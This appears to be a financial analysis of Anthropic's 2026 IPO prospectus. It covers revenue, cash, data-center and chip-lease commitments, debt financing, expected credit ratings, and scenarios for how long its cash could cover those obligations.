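There was no sign yet of weaker demand for computing. Morgan Stanley expected the largest companies to raise their spending again in 2027, and Anthropic had committed in July to a 20-year lease in Kentucky. Investors doubted whether future revenue would cover the spending, but their doubts were not evidence that customers were leaving data centers empty. Any weakness was also unlikely to show so soon, because most of the leases from the boom had years to run.

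Faisal (2026) reports in *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* that on December 4 TeraWulf was preparing to sell about $5 billion of junk bonds for a 401-megawatt data center for Anthropic in Kentucky. Anthropic's leases are worth about $19 billion, or $950 million a year. TeraWulf would add about $1 billion of its own, so lenders would still provide roughly five sixths of the money. The sale would fit Epoch AI's August argument that finance would not soon limit the leading AI companies.

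Google has agreed to support the rent until Anthropic earns an investment-grade rating. Bondholders could therefore be worse off if Anthropic reached BBB-, the lowest such rating, because they would lose Google's support and depend on a much weaker company than Alphabet, which S&P rates AA+. They also have to wait for the rent, because TeraWulf expects to open the first part only in the second half of 2027 and finish in 2028.

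S&P expected credit to remain available in 2027, though weaker borrowers might pay more and lose access to the market sooner, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026). Lenders had become more cautious about some data centers, but S&P noted that spreads, the extra interest that companies pay over government bonds, were still unusually narrow.

Refinancing was the risk least tested in practice, because most of the loans that worried Moody's don't fall due until 2027 or later. Higher rates would already make many replacement loans more expensive. The Bank of England is studying how private lenders would behave in a severe downturn, but it plans to publish its full results in the second quarter of 2027, after some of those loans have come due.

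## Autumn 2026: What Anthropic's prospectus shows about its obligations

The rent Anthropic pays is supposed to repay the June chip loan and much of the debt that followed it. Until the autumn, most lenders had to judge the company by its run-rate revenue, a few selected results and leaks to the press. Its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, showed how much money Anthropic had and how much it had promised to pay.

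### The filing and the share sale

Anthropic filed confidentially in June and publicly on October 26, 2026. Its *S-1*, the registration statement that contains the prospectus, left the price and number of shares blank. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, proposed 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Anthropic and some of its shareholders then sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the banks running the sale used an option to buy 147 million more.

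Trading began on Nasdaq on November 19, and the sale closed the next day. Anthropic (2026) also sold shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Reports of the money raised differ because they count different parts of the sale:

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $81.3 billion | The public sale without the banks' extra shares |
| $93.5 billion | The whole public sale |
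| $119.5 billion | The public sale and the $26.0 billion private sale |
| $117.6 billion | Anthropic's share of that total, before fees |

The smallest figure for the amount raised appeared first, in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Even that amount was a record for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, exceeding the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June.

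The seven private buyers all sell chips, memory or computing power, so some of their $26 billion will probably return to them as orders. The $91.6 billion Anthropic received from the public sale is better evidence of what independent investors think of the company.

### Revenue, profit and cash

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, puts second-quarter revenue at $11.5 billion, which leaves $4.8 billion for the first quarter. Anthropic reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than the $16.8 billion it had shown investors in October.

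| 2026 | Revenue | At an annual rate | Growth from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.8 billion | $19 billion | |
| Second quarter | $11.5 billion | $46 billion | 140% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $68 billion | 48% |

These results support the run rates reported in the spring. Annualized second-quarter revenue was $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate for May.

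Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). It then made an operating profit in both the second and third quarters of 2026 on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs, often including pay in shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an adjusted margin of 11% for the third quarter, or about $1.9 billion.

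Anthropic also reported a loss of about $80 billion, almost none of it in cash. Mowshowitz explains that most of the loss came from notes whose value rises with Anthropic's share price. As the company became more valuable, it had to record a larger liability for them.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow at $3.9 billion for the first half, and *“黑色星期五”的导火索* (2026), a Wallstreetcn article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, cites an estimate of $3.5 billion in free cash flow. The two are consistent if Mowshowitz's figure is cash from operations, because free cash flow subtracts the $482 million Anthropic spent on property and equipment. At the end of June, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and about $19 billion in short-term investments, or $131 billion in all.

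Computing cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue, down from 160% in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of this spending went to serving customers, so Claude earns far more than it costs to run. In a difficult year, Anthropic could do less research and rent fewer chips, but only where its contracts allow. It would also risk losing customers to companies with newer models.

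### What Anthropic has promised to pay

*Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives the largest reported total, $900.9 billion through 2045, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026.

The first year's payments, which don't include staff costs, are about 8% of the total. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate for the year, these payments would equal 104% of it. If revenue averaged $100 billion over the year, they would equal 71%.

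The other $830 billion averages about $45 billion a year through 2045, but payments will probably be concentrated around the end of the decade, because leases on Broadcom's equipment last only five years and the leases that Anthropic had signed by June all start by 2028. If two thirds of the $830 billion fell due in the five years from October 2027, Anthropic would owe about $111 billion a year during that period.

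Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, gives the main parts of the October total:

| Type of commitment | End of 2025 | June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $50.2 billion | $321.4 billion |
| Fixed or minimum purchases | $54.6 billion | $265.6 billion |
| Agreements signed or changed after June 30 | | About $245 billion more |

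Together these come to $832 billion, in line with the "more than $800 billion" in many October reports. But Global Data Center Hub warns that the measures overlap and can't simply be added. Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing. Almazora's $518 billion dates from September, before the filing was public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) highlights $441 billion, which must cover only some of the commitments.

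Anthropic's commitments under leases that had not yet begun were almost as large as Microsoft's, which were $329 billion at the same date. Microsoft has S&P's highest credit rating and decades of profits. Anthropic had only just had its first profitable quarter, even on an adjusted basis.

### Which payments Anthropic could avoid

Anthropic does not owe the $900.9 billion today. It will owe much of that sum only as landlords and suppliers deliver, and it could cancel at least one large agreement.

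| Commitment | Amount | When Anthropic might not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Long power and data-center contracts | Part of the totals above | Rarely, because it owes the minimum even if it uses nothing |
| Leases not yet begun | $321.4 billion at June 30 | If the building or chips never arrive |
| Computing from SpaceX | Nearly $45 billion through May 2029 | After 90 days' notice |
| Guarantee of another company's power contract | Up to $500 million | If that company pays its own bills |
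| Further TPU computing, 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion | Only an estimate, so not in the October totals |

The power contracts are the firmest obligations. Some have initial terms of 20 years, with payments that rise every year. They are "take-or-pay", meaning Anthropic pays for the agreed amount whether or not it uses it. Some planned data centers will also burn natural gas on site, and Anthropic has to cover the cost of the fuel without a cap. If gas prices rose sharply, it could owe more than the minimum payments.

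The power contracts will also last much longer than the chips. If a 20-year power contract and a five-year chip lease start at the same time, the contract has 15 years left when the lease ends. Anthropic will then need more chips, or another user for the site.

A delay in finishing a data center usually delays Anthropic's payments, but it also delays revenue from the chips. Part of Broadcom's later TPU supply also depends on Anthropic's continued commercial success, so Anthropic's spending on those chips might shrink if its business did badly.

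The SpaceX agreement is the easiest to leave. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the price as $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice, so it is never firmly committed to much more than $3.75 billion. SpaceX can cancel too, and might do so if another customer offered more. It isn't clear whether the $900.9 billion includes the whole agreement, only the notice period or none of it.

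Anthropic could also try to rent out computing power it didn't need, but its contracts may restrict this. It published 33 exhibits with the October filing and blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including chip prices (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Even with permission to rent out capacity, Anthropic would probably have to accept a low price in a slump.

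### Where the June loan appears in the accounts

Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which pieced together Anthropic's finances before the filing, lists the Apollo deal as an "off-balance-sheet chip lease". The SPV's loan does stay off Anthropic's balance sheet, but Anthropic has to record the lease there as the racks become available.

The first racks were due only in mid-2026, so at the end of June most of the rent on the chips financed by the Apollo loan was probably still among the $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun. At roughly $8.2 billion a year, the rent would total about $41 billion over five years. That is about an eighth of those leases and less than 5% of the $900.9 billion Anthropic has promised to pay.

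许 reports that Anthropic had no debt on its own balance sheet at the end of June. This doesn't settle whether Anthropic will have to consolidate the SPV, because the loan was only three weeks old and the SPV had probably drawn very little of it. Accounts from the end of 2026 onward will be better evidence.

Some earlier assumptions about Anthropic's finances also need correcting. When investors bought the B notes in June, Anthropic was still unprofitable for the year but was in the middle of its first quarter of adjusted profit. It also had more money than its latest fundraising suggested, with $131 billion at the end of June. The chips cost about 27% of that, so Anthropic could have bought them outright. It chose to lease them, presumably to keep cash for everything else it had ordered.

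### Broadcom's other promise to Anthropic

The exhibits also give more detail on the $42 billion that Broadcom may lend Anthropic, which is separate from Broadcom's guarantee of the June loan. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes a fee every quarter. Anthropic can cover some of those fees with notes, or promises to pay later, instead of cash. Rijo quotes the agreement as ruling out any cash payment from Broadcom to Anthropic.

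The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". Interest is added to the balance each quarter. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way and left the notes outstanding for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion at 9% or $1.90 billion at 13%. The notes would help it through a temporary cash shortage (though perhaps not after a default), but they would be an expensive way to pay rent for long.

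The agreement took effect on March 31, more than two months before the Apollo loan closed. If Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was still wary of guaranteeing a customer's debt in March, he must have either changed his mind quickly or been more comfortable lending to Anthropic directly.

### The expected junk rating

In June KBRA privately gave Anthropic a rating of BB+, one step below investment grade, with a stable outlook. The rating was for the June deal's junior debt, the B notes, and became public only in October, when the Financial Times obtained documents about it.

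KBRA had limited information for its rating. Anthropic gave it revenue, adjusted operating income and a second-quarter forecast, but not free cash flow or EBITDA. KBRA used a risk score instead of a full financial model, according to 许, and had not received the detailed terms of Broadcom's $42 billion of notes. Second-quarter revenue later beat the forecast of $10.9 billion, but the rating is still weak evidence of how Anthropic would cope with a bad year.

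Ratings from the three largest agencies matter more to investors. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reports that bankers for the two companies were pressing for quick investment-grade ratings in September. Blackstone had told its investment partners for months that it expected Anthropic to get an investment-grade rating by the end of the year. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Ifeng, Blackstone said in late October, after guidance from the agencies, that a rating in the BB range or above was more likely. The BB range covers the three steps just below investment grade.

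Moody's, S&P and Fitch had not formally rated Anthropic by November 1, and there is no report that any of them has since. The share sale doesn't seem to have changed expectations. On November 23, *Anthropic-Schulden* (Seyfferth, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Wall Street still expected a junk rating. International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026) linked this to doubts about whether Anthropic could generate enough cash to sustain its expansion. Since Anthropic can raise more than $100 billion and is still expected to get a junk rating, investors must be worried mainly about its future payments.

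A junk rating would raise Anthropic's borrowing costs because many insurers and pension funds have to limit how much junk debt they hold. The October chip financing includes about $19.5 billion of junior debt, so each extra percentage point of interest on it would cost about $195 million a year. But a BB rating, which is a junk rating, would help lenders to TeraWulf's Kentucky data center because it would keep Google's support for the rent in place.

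### How a junk-rated tenant can support investment-grade notes

A note's rating measures the risk of that note. The SPV's senior notes depend on Anthropic's rent, but Broadcom's guarantee and the racks also back them. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its other creditors would generally have no claim on the racks, because the SPV owns them.

Suppose Anthropic has a 12% chance of defaulting within five years, roughly what the interest rate on the B notes implied, and that if it defaulted, there would be a 5% chance that Broadcom couldn't pay. The second figure should be higher than Broadcom's ordinary risk of default because a slump in AI would hurt both companies. The chance of both failing to pay would then be 0.6%, which makes a missed payment on the senior notes about twenty times less likely than a missed rent payment by Anthropic. Even if both failed to pay, the senior lenders would receive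 money from the sale of the racks.

The B notes lack Broadcom's guarantee, so their rating stays close to Anthropic's. A downgrade of Anthropic would therefore affect the B notes much more than the senior notes. Investors in the senior notes have more reason to worry about a downgrade of Broadcom.

### Can Anthropic keep paying?

The optimistic case starts with Anthropic's money. The $131 billion it held at the end of June and the $117.6 billion from the share sale add up to about $249 billion, or three and a half times the first year's commitments. Third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times that of a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, so Anthropic depends less on any one customer than Oracle depends on OpenAI.

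A pessimistic estimate by Kevin Paffrath, who runs a finance channel on YouTube, circulated widely at the end of October. He calculated that Anthropic would need about 17 years of profits to meet its commitments. He took $800 billion, subtracted $231 billion for cash and the expected share sale, and divided the rest by an assumed profit of $32 billion a year. But profit is what remains after a company has paid for that year's computing, so he counted much of the same computing twice. He also assumed that revenue would stay at $80 billion, although he expects it to grow quickly.

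A better test is how long the cash would last if growth stopped. In the next table, revenue stays at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, and staff and other costs outside the commitments are assumed to take $20 billion of that. The remaining $48 billion goes toward the commitments, and Anthropic pays the rest of them from the $249 billion.

| Commitments due each year | Shortfall | How long $249 billion would last |
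|---|---|---|
| $71 billion, as in the first year | $23 billion | About 11 years |
| $111 billion, as in the earlier illustration | $63 billion | About 4 years |

If Anthropic paid the lower amount for one year and the higher amount after that, it would run out of money around mid-2031. By then, it would have paid most of the rent on the June chips, so even the B investors might lose little. Lenders to a building with a 20-year lease would still have most of the lease to wait out.

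Anthropic would use up the money much faster if its revenue fell or it made new commitments, and it has been adding commitments quickly. Its customers can leave within months if a competitor's model is better or cheaper, while some of its own contracts last 20 years. Revenue growth slowed from 140% in the second quarter to 48% in the third. That is still very fast, but Anthropic's spending commitments are sized for a much larger business than it has now.

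Anthropic could also lose some of its outside funding if growth slowed. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the exhibits. Anthropic could try to sell more shares instead, but investors would probably pay much less for them after a year of disappointing revenue.
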